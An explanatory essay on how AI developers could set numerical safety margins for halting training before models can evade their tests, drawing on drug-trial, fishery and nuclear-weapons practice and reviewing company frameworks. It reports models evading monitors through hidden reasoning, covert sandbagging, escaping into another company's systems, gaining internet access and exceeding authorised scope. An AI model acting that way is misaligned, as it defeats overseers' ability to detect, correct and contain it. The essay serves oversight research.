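Escalation with overdose control limits this kind of risk explicitly. According to *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials*, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks developed the method partly to expose fewer patients to toxic doses. Doctors fit a curve of risk against dose and update it as results come in. The next patient gets the highest dose *x* for which

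*P*(maximum tolerated dose ≤ *x*, given the results so far) ≤ *α*

The cap, *α*, is typically 25%. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used this figure.

Suppose the best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose is 100 milligrams, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve. The table shows the highest dose doctors could give.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Cap of 25% | Cap of 5% |
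|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 93 mg | 84 mg |
| 20 mg | 87 mg | 67 mg |
| 40 mg | 73 mg | 34 mg |

A fixed safety factor would give the same dose in every row. With a probability cap, the margin narrows as doctors learn more. The cap also reflects how much worse they consider an overdose than an underdose. If harm rises in proportion to the size of the error, a cap of *α* treats each milligram too many as (1 − *α*)/*α* times as bad as each milligram too few. That is three times as bad for a cap of 25% and 19 times as bad for a cap of 5%.

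Some versions of this method relax the cap as the trial goes on. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) warn in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* that these versions may recommend a higher dose just after a patient has had a severe reaction. They propose making the cap depend on the side effects seen so far. An AI developer could similarly rule out a larger training step straight after a worrying test result, even if its statistical model recommended one.

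Developers shouldn't copy the 25% figure, though. Many patients in these trials have advanced cancer and few other options. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* cites a review of 460 early trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to treatment, so there is some benefit to weigh against the risk. The cap also applies to each dose separately. A developer that took 12 training steps, each with an independent 25% chance of crossing the evasion threshold, would have a 97% chance of crossing it at least once.

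Doctors can also see most overdoses, so they can treat the patient, update the curve and lower the next dose. But crossing the evasion threshold may produce no visible sign, and the next test results may be falsely reassuring. The method would therefore have to keep a developer from crossing the threshold, because it can't be relied on to bring the developer back below it.

### Catch limits that shrink with uncertainty

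US fisheries managers set a buffer using two numbers, one for uncertainty and one for acceptable risk. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Fact Sheet* describes the west coast method. Scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the most that boats can catch in a year without overfishing the stock, and choose σ to represent the uncertainty in that estimate. The council, which makes policy, chooses P\*, the acceptable probability of exceeding the true limit.

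The usual calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

acceptable catch = estimated overfishing limit × e^(*z*σ)

Here *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P\* of the area to its left. It is −0.13 for a P\* of 45%, −0.67 for 25% and −1.28 for 10%. Suppose the estimated limit is 1,000 tonnes. The values of σ below are illustrative.

| Knowledge of the stock | σ | Catch if P\* is 45% | Catch if P\* is 25% | Catch if P\* is 10% |
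|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 939 tonnes | 714 tonnes | 527 tonnes |
| Moderate | 1 | 882 tonnes | 509 tonnes | 278 tonnes |
| Poor | 2 | 778 tonnes | 260 tonnes | 77 tonnes |

A P\* of 50% would leave no buffer. The Pacific council allows up to 45% for groundfish, which leaves a thin buffer for a well-studied stock. Managers may accept such odds because they can cut the catch later and give the stock time to recover.

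The division of responsibility may be more useful to AI than the percentages. Evaluators could estimate the error in an evasion score, and a regulator or another independent body could decide how much risk of crossing the threshold is acceptable. This would make it harder for a developer to hide a choice about risk inside a technical estimate. The developer would also have a commercial reason to improve its tests, since a smaller error would let it scale further at the same risk.

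The buffers can also grow with time. NMFS (2019), a report by the US fisheries agency, describes new values of σ that are higher overall and rise each year after a stock assessment. The buffers increased most for stocks that are poorly understood or infrequently assessed. An allowance for later gains in evasion capability would grow in the same way.

A limit can become riskier even if nobody changes it. NMFS (2017) proposed a catch limit of 106,000 pounds a year for bottom-dwelling fish around American Samoa. At that limit, the estimated probability of overfishing rose from 22.9% in 2016 to 37% in 2017.

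The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of σ. Scientists can estimate σ by comparing repeated assessments of the same stock, but this misses any error that all the assessments share. The North Pacific council therefore uses "risk tables", which the CCIEA team (2024) describes as a standard way to record concerns about the ecosystem or the assessment itself. Scientists can recommend a further reduction in the catch based on these concerns. For AI, such a table could record that a model has a new architecture or that its written reasoning has become shorter, even if nobody knows how to include those changes in σ.

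### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but its weapons laboratories still have to assess every year whether the weapons would work. In 2001 they began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says the agency in charge had endorsed QMU as its main way of assessing the weapons. The laboratories combine computer simulations with old test results, smaller experiments and expert judgement.

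For each critical stage of an explosion, they estimate the level needed for success and the level the weapon will reach. The margin, *M*, is the difference between the two, and *U* is the total uncertainty. The National Academies, which reviewed the method at Congress's request, illustrate it with a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10:

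*M*/*U* = (150 − 100) / (10 + 5) = 3.3

A ratio well above 1 justifies confidence, while one close to 1 calls for a careful look. The same calculation works for AI, except that a model has to stay below its threshold, while a weapon has to end up above it. If the evasion threshold is 50, give or take 10, and a model scores 20, give or take 15, then *M*/*U* is 30/25, or 1.2. Including the threshold's uncertainty matters for AI because developers don't know exactly when their detection tools become unreliable.

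The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009) supported wider use of QMU but found serious gaps. Its most detailed chapter on the subject, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, points out that the laboratories had no agreed definition of *U*, so some uncertainties might represent one standard deviation and others two. If errors follow a bell curve, a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 2 means a 2.3% chance of failure in the first case and about 0.003% in the second. Two AI developers could likewise report the same ratio while accepting very different risks.

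Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve suggests. The simulations leave out some physical processes and represent others crudely, and scientists rarely ran the old explosive tests near the thresholds. The laboratories often estimated uncertainty by varying a simulation's inputs and seeing how much the result changed, which can't reveal a process the simulation leaves out. The reviewers also found that the list of critical stages was incomplete, that nobody had a settled way to combine all the uncertainties, and that the method would still rely heavily on expert judgement.

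These are good reasons not to treat *M*/*U* as a guarantee. The ratio may be more useful for showing how a margin changes over time. Scientists can use it, for example, to decide when to replace an ageing part. JASON (2026), a report by a group of scientists who advise the US government, defines the lifetime of a weapon's plutonium core as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. A developer could define the lifetime of an AI safety assessment similarly.

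The National Academies also distinguish between two situations that can both appear in a report as "90% reliable". In one, 90% of the weapons work. In the other, the weapons are all alike, and there is a 90% chance that they all work and a 10% chance that none does. Using two weapons raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first situation but leaves it at 90% in the second.

A "10% chance of evasion" is ambiguous in the same way. If a model gets past the monitor in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 0.001% chance of getting past it five times in a row. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect the model's method at all, the chance of getting past it five times is still 10%. Repeating the same test reduces the first kind of risk but not the second, just as testing more monkeys would not have shown that TGN1412 was dangerous.

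## What margins do AI developers and regulators use now?

Early company rules on dangerous AI capabilities set numerical safety margins. Current rules rely mostly on judgement. As far as is publicly known, no developer or regulator has set a numerical margin for a model's ability to evade its tests.

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve company policies. They differ in what triggers action, which errors their margins cover, and whether a company must stop training a model that exceeds a threshold.

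### Buffers measured in computing power

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It planned to test its models each time effective compute rose fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to leave a buffer between its warning tests and the dangerous level, equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute. If its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training.

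The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, took a similar approach. It defined "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk unless Google added safeguards. Google aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The warning tests had to be easy enough that Google was confident a model would pass them at least one such interval before it reached a critical level.

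Both buffers mainly cover the jump between two checks. Converting them to doublings of effective compute shows how much they leave for anything else.

| Policy | Growth between tests | Buffer | Left for delays and other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold (2 doublings) | Sixfold (2.6 doublings) | 0.6 doublings |
| Google, 2024 | Sixfold (2.6 doublings) | Sixfold (2.6 doublings) | None |

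Suppose a model narrowly misses the warning score, and training continues for half a doubling while evaluators run the next test. Anthropic's buffer would barely cover the delay. With Google's buffer, the model could pass the critical level before anyone acted, unless the warning tests were easier than the policy required.

A compute buffer automatically leaves a wider gap in scores when capability grows faster. Using the invented growth rates from earlier, if a model gains 60 rating points per doubling of compute, a sixfold buffer below an evasion threshold of 50 puts the warning score at about 29. If it gains 120, the warning score falls to about 14. But a developer has to predict the growth rate to choose the warning score, and abilities related to evasion have sometimes risen much faster than would have been predicted from earlier models.

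Google's 2024 buffer did not apply to evasion anyway. The company listed protection against misaligned AI as future work.

### Google's stealth level

By April 2026, when it published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google had added "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks of significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness" when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

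This is close to an evasion threshold, but it covers only basic oversight. A model could reach it and still fail to get past a developer's strongest tools, so the level might serve as an early warning. But Google has no higher level for stealth. The critical levels in the same part of the framework concern how far models speed up or automate AI research.

Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the risk that the model is misaligned. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought. It requires such safeguards only for outside release and high-risk internal use. Training can continue without them as long as Google considers the model's security adequate.

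Google can also accept the risk of deploying such a model if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. That judgment depends on how likely the model is to scheme, which is the disputed question a capability limit was supposed to avoid.

### Alert thresholds that can move

Google also sets alert thresholds for its critical levels, which are meant to warn if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds can draw on test results, expert judgement and other information. Google calls the distance between an alert threshold and a critical level its safety buffer. The framework no longer gives a number for this buffer, but describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels.

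A model may improve by more than a small margin between assessments. An alert threshold slightly below the danger line would have given no warning of GPT-6 Astra's jump in ability to evade a monitor that read only its reasoning. Google says, however, that it may test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress makes the margin inadequate.

In its framework, Google promises alert thresholds only for critical levels. It also uses early warning tests to see how close a model is to the stealth level, but it does not explicitly commit to an alert threshold below that level. A model could therefore go from an ordinary result to the stealth level without crossing any threshold that Google had set in advance.

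When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

Changing an alert threshold after a model crosses it can be sensible, because crossing it is supposed to trigger a closer assessment, which may show that the first test was too easy. A threshold that every new model crosses would soon be useless. But when a company changes the threshold after its own model crosses it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company fixed a flawed test or relaxed its standards. If the threshold is for evasion, a sandbagging model might also do badly in the closer assessment. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change would at least let others judge whether it was justified.

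Google has also changed when it tests. It now does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, then checks whether later versions are different enough to need another. It still assesses checkpoints during development, but the framework no longer ties the tests to a sixfold rise in compute. This gives Google more freedom to respond to improvements that compute doesn't measure, but outsiders can no longer calculate how far a model might advance between tests.

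The 2024 version also included a promise to pause further development or deployment, or to add protocols, if a model reached a warning score before its safeguards were ready. The 2026 version has no equivalent general pause on training, but further development still requires adequate security.

### Anthropic's later versions

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to lengthen the interval between tests for gains from fine-tuning and similar methods from three months to six. If these gains arrive at a steady rate, the part of the safety margin that covers them must double.

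Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on published risk reports and on roadmaps for future safety work. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Its decision to pause can therefore depend on how capable competitors' models are, as well as its own.

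### OpenAI's levels and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so reaching Critical can delay training until the safeguards are sufficient.

Neither level applies to evasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities as "Tracked Categories", for which the company has established tests and safeguards. It lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "Research Categories", which OpenAI thought could cause severe harm but which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. One criterion is that the risk must be measurable, so a capability that is dangerous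 mainly because it defeats measurement could remain untracked.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its safety framework. Most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI no longer thinks it fits the systems the company is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further towards controlling training itself. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. It acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

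According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds" for this. That part of the guidelines bears directly on sandbagging. OpenAI would also stop automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training, so that they don't teach the model to hide its thinking.

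Choosing a blocking threshold would be hard. Each of the six OpenAI models that Hsu and Arnesen compared remarked on being tested in at least 57% of test cases, so any threshold below that would have blocked them all. A higher threshold would allow models that often recognise tests. Developers could instead compare how often a model makes these remarks in tests and in real use, but a model that stopped writing them down would satisfy either rule.

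The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, which is a sensible place to start because Astra's control over its written reasoning rose during that stage. But they would not cover a decision to pretrain a larger model or changes people make after training.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before outside release. OpenAI tests monitorability during training and before deployment, and it considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. Such a review can account for many errors at once, including some that nobody knows how to quantify. However, OpenAI has not published a score at which a model would fail.

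OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared thresholds, starting with monitorability, is a considerable change from April 2025, when the company did not track sandbagging or the undermining of safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) says the proposal builds on an essay in which Jakub Pachocki asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Such an agreement would resemble a halt that lasts until detection tools catch up.

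The proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the limits. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would need a version of that scale that others could reproduce before using it to set a margin.

### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the clearest requirement to leave a margin. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and covers risks including loss of control.

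Under Measure 4.1, developers normally define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier has to be higher than the model has reached so far. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin that reflects uncertainty about three things:

- the sources of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
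- the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- the safeguards, such as the chance that someone or something gets around them

Under-elicitation is another name for the elicitation gap. Using past accuracy to set a margin resembles the nuclear regulators' practice of judging from earlier errors how large unknown errors might be. A developer could record its forecasts of evasion scores and widen the margin whenever a new model scores higher than forecast.

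The Code requires each developer to propose and justify a margin appropriate for the risk, but it sets no minimum width. Two companies could therefore follow the same measure and stop at very different scores, like the manufacturers who chose different guard bands.

Under the Code's next measure, a developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it expects a risk to become unacceptable soon, it must take suitable measures before proceeding. This could require it to halt before the model reaches a dangerous tier, although it can also avoid halting by adding safeguards.

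The obligations that the Code helps companies meet have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the Code. A company that doesn't follow it has to show that it meets the obligations in some other way. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, too little time to establish how wide a margin it will accept.

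Google's policy already mentions some of the uncertainties that the Code's margin must reflect, but Google does not attach a margin to them. Under the policy, the risk assessment before a release "could" take into account capability gains after the assessment and the chance that Google's mitigations are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach under the AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, the risk that models it uses internally will get around oversight. Internal use matters because a developer that scales past the evasion threshold will have a dangerous model in-house before releasing it.

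California's law requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't prescribe a margin. The United States has no national equivalent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on capability.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What triggers action | Does the margin have a number? | Errors the margin covers | Does crossing stop training? |
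|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Warning tests | Yes, sixfold effective compute | Growth between tests, with a little left over | Yes, until safeguards are ready |
| Google, 2024 | Warning tests | Yes, sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | Growth between tests | Possibly, unless extra protocols are enough |
| Google, 2026, critical levels | An alert threshold | No | Growth before the next assessment | Not if security is adequate |
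| Google, 2026, stealth level | Reaching the level | No alert threshold promised | None specified | Not if security is adequate |
| OpenAI, current framework | Reaching High or Critical in a tracked category | No | None specified | At Critical, if safeguards are insufficient |
| EU Code | A risk that is unacceptable or soon will be | A margin is required, but without a number | Later gains, under-elicitation, past inaccuracy, weak safeguards | Yes, until the risk is acceptable |

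Some rules deal with test errors by improving the tests instead of adding to the margin. Google tries to use suitable scaffolding and inference-time compute, so that its tests reflect systems people are likely to build with the model. This should narrow the elicitation gap, but Google's framework doesn't specify how much margin to add for the rest. Neither of the two numerical buffers included a separate allowance for sampling noise or sandbagging.

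Outside reviewers have found similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most of the twelve had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified the capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

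The scores apply to written policies, several of which have since changed, and don't measure how carefully a company behaves. A developer may stop when its policy doesn't require it to, or continue despite a stricter policy that requires it to stop. The halts of 2026 are therefore a useful check on how the rules work in practice.

### What led to the halts of 2026?

OpenAI has described several pauses in some detail. The table shows what it stopped and why.

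| When | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal access to a long-running model | Behaviour that its tests had missed |
| July | Some use of frontier models in research clusters | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Work on Astra without stronger security | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The incident and the cyber tests |
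| September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model that gained limited internet access |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not met safety standards |

The first pause came after OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. No test score triggered the pause, because the existing tests hadn't shown the problem. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity, so it restored limited access.

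The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing, also involved an error in estimating capability. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was already reserving its closest monitoring for the work it considered riskiest, and a wider safety margin in deciding what to monitor might have led it to monitor the model before the incident.

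According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Sol is the generation before Astra, so OpenAI in effect begins this monitoring one generation early. This is a margin of sorts for when to monitor a model, but it doesn't determine when to stop scaling.

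OpenAI's pause on 7 August came closest to the kind of rule a safety margin needs. The company had defined Critical cyber capability in advance, and its framework called for safeguards during development at that level. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

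OpenAI acted once it could no longer show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, like a manufacturer that sets a guard band inside a limit. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, work on the model could have continued under weaker controls until then.

The "cannot rule out" standard sets a margin with no fixed width. With a precise test, a developer would act only when a model is just below the threshold, which is reasonable. If the test is poor, the result depends on the reviewer, because a cautious one can rarely rule anything out and an optimistic one may do so too easily. The standard also works badly against sandbagging, since a model that hides its ability could give the developer grounds to rule out a level the model has already reached.

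The two-week pause in August combined this assessment with a response to the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. Smaller runs during a pause like this may reveal a problem before the large run begins.

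Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model got limited access to the live internet through a gap in the network controls. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, abandoned further training of the model, and then paused other work on its most capable models. It would resume that work only after closing the gap and testing the system further.

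Monitoring raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. A developer that bases its margin on the response time in its written procedures could therefore underestimate delays. OpenAI has since introduced a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of an instruction, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to give that instruction.

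OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it gives as an example of needing more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was therefore a response to a failed test of behaviour, and OpenAI has not published a pass mark or a margin for that test.

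Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company said this decision was independent of any security incident. The delay differs in that respect from most of OpenAI's pauses, but no public account links it to a capability threshold or a safety margin.

None of these halts is known to have begun because a model's evasion score reached a limit. GPT-6 Astra's sharp rise on OpenAI's evasion tests might have triggered a halt, but the rule would have needed to specify which monitor to use, because Astra's results depended heavily on what information the monitor had access to.

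## How would one calculate a stopping point?

To calculate its safety margin, a developer needs a scale, a threshold on that scale, and an allowance for each error that could hide how capable a model is. Most of the difficulty is in choosing these inputs, since the arithmetic is easy. The example below is invented, except for the test results cited later.

### A scale of doublings

The example measures models by their time horizon without written reasoning, which is the length of task, in minutes of human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Ward and colleagues want AI companies to track this figure because a model could hide at least that much thinking from people and monitors.

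Suppose the detection tools become unreliable once a model can do 32 minutes of such work. If a test understates the horizon by a factor of 1.5 and later improvements double it, the two errors multiply. It is easier to count in doublings, because then they add. A factor of 2 is one doubling, and a factor of 1.5 is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. The stopping point is

stopping point = threshold / 2^margin

where the margin is the sum of the allowances, in doublings.

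| Allowance | Assumed size | Doublings | Limit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 32 minutes |
| Elicitation gap | Factor of 1.5 | 0.58 | 21 minutes |
| Later gains | Factor of 2 | 1.00 | 11 minutes |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 0.5 doublings | 0.82 | 6 minutes |
| Jump between checks | Factor of 2 | 1.00 | 3 minutes |

The margin is 3.4 doublings, so the developer halts when a model scores about 3 minutes. The noise allowance is 1.645 standard deviations, which covers 95% of cases when only errors in one direction matter. Only scores that are too low matter here, because a score that is too high may cause a needless halt but can't let a model pass the threshold unnoticed.

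This scale measures only part of a model's ability to evade its safety tests. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) treats reasoning without a chain of thought and control over the chain of thought as two imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. A developer would need a separate limit for control over the chain of thought, and preferably one for direct evasion scores too. The same method works for evasion scores in rating points, which are also logarithmic.

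### When to add errors and when to let them cancel

Engineers often combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For the four allowances, this gives

√(0.58² + 1² + 0.82² + 1²) ≈ 1.7 doublings

and a stopping point of 9.6 minutes, about three times as high as before.

This rule is right for independent errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, because they partly cancel. Suppose there are four such errors, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Their total would have a standard deviation of 1 doubling, so a margin of 1.6 doublings would cover 95% of cases. Adding a separate 95% margin for each error would give 3.3 doublings, which the total error would exceed in about one case in 2,000.

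In the worked example, only noise can cause error in either direction. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, later improvements add to what it can do, and further training usually does too, so these errors don't cancel. If the elicitation gap, the later gains and the jump all turn out as assumed, they multiply the horizon by 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6. Even with no test noise, a model that scores 9.6 minutes would end up at 58 minutes, far past the threshold. A model that scores 3 minutes would end up at 18, which leaves room for noise.

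The developer should therefore add the known one-sided errors in full and use the square-root rule only for the uncertainty around them:

margin = sum of average errors + 1.645 × √(sum of squared standard deviations)

Nuclear engineers make the same separation between a bias and the uncertainty in it, as guidance in the Federal Register (2006) sets out.

### Using the jumps that have happened

The assumed jump of one doubling is much smaller than some recent jumps. UK AISI's estimates rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, or 3.1 doublings. On a broader set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5 and a central estimate of 18.7 minutes for Astra, or 2.6 doublings over two releases. The table varies the jump and keeps the other three allowances fixed.

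| Basis for the jump | Jump (doublings) | Total margin | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year, with checks every three months | 0.25 | 2.7 | 5.1 minutes |
| The invented example | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 to Astra, broader tasks | 2.6 | 5.0 | 58 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, UK AISI's mathematics test | 3.1 | 5.5 | 42 seconds |

The first row uses the long-run trend, which *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) extended to a median forecast of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and more than 25 minutes by 2030. Gould and Ward warned that these projections were very uncertain, and Astra reached the range they had forecast for 2030 within months.

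The last two rows may be too cautious. Each observed jump is the difference between two noisy estimates, so subtracting another allowance for noise partly counts the same error twice. UK AISI's figure for Astra may also be too high.

The jumps also took place between releases, but a developer can test more often. If growth were steady and the developer tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the largest jump would fall from 3.1 doublings to 0.31, and the stopping point would rise from 42 seconds to 4.9 minutes. If half the growth instead happened between two consecutive checkpoints, the stopping point would be 2.1 minutes. Frequent tests can therefore reduce the margin using fairly few resources, provided that the developer pauses training while it waits for the results.

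The sequence from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra also provides a rough check of the two rules. With a stopping point of 3 minutes, a developer would have halted at GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 3.6 minutes. With a stopping point of 9.6 minutes, it would have continued, and its next release would have scored 30.9 minutes. If the elicitation gap is a factor of 1.5, that model's true horizon would be 46 minutes. This is a single case with an invented threshold, but it shows how the square-root rule can fail.

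### If current models are already past it

All three models are above 42 seconds, and above or roughly at 3 minutes. A model past the stopping point may still be below the threshold where it could evade its tests, but the developer can no longer be confident that the next step in scaling will keep it there.

The allowance for a jump matters only if training continues. Without it, the margin in the example is 2.4 doublings, a factor of 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes would become at most 19 minutes, which is below the 32-minute threshold, so the developer could keep using the model but not scale it further. Astra's 30.9 minutes would become 2.7 hours, well past the threshold. To keep using Astra under this argument, the developer would need detection tools that still worked against a model with a 2.7-hour horizon, and to resume scaling, it would need tools that worked up to 5.5 hours.

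Direct tests suggest that Astra may be below the threshold for evading safety tests through hidden reasoning but above it for covert sandbagging. OpenAI asked the model to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem during a programming task and hide the answer in its code. Astra normally needs to reason through such problems in writing, and a monitor that could see everything it wrote and did always noticed. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried covert sandbagging, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

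A low score on a later test can't restore confidence in a model above the threshold, because the model may be sandbagging. The developer has to improve its detection tools, go back to a weaker model, or rely on protections that work even when detection fails. For example, OpenAI has put Astra and similar models under stricter isolation and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use. Isolation can limit the damage from an undetected attempt, but the evaluation may fail for the same reasons as other tests.

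Waiting for the next model is unlikely to help. In a summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi thinks monitoring the written reasoning of OpenAI's models has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, but he accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

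### Halting at a chosen level of risk

A fixed allowance of one doubling for later gains hides the developer's uncertainty, since the gains might be half a doubling or two doublings. In a probabilistic version, the developer gives each error a range of possible values and stops when the chance of being over the threshold exceeds a stated tolerance.

| Source of error | Average (doublings) | Standard deviation |
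|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Later gains | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jump between checks | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Position of the threshold | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row is new, because the developer doesn't know exactly when its tools become unreliable. The averages add up to 2.58 doublings. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the summed squares, or 1.04. If they also follow bell curves, the chance that the model will be over the threshold is

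*P*(over) = 1 − Φ((log₂ threshold − log₂ score − 2.58) / 1.04)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Each tolerance then gives a different stopping point.

| Tolerated chance of being over the threshold | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 minutes |
| 25% | 3.3 minutes |
| 10% | 2.1 minutes |
| 5% | 1.6 minutes |
| 1% | 59 seconds |

A model that scores 3 minutes, the stopping point from the first calculation, has about a 21% chance of ending up over the threshold. For one that scores 9.6 minutes, the chance is 79%. The first calculation allowed for 95% of the noise but treated everything else as certain, so it did not give 95% confidence overall. The acceptable chance depends on how bad it would be to cross the threshold and how much would be lost by halting.

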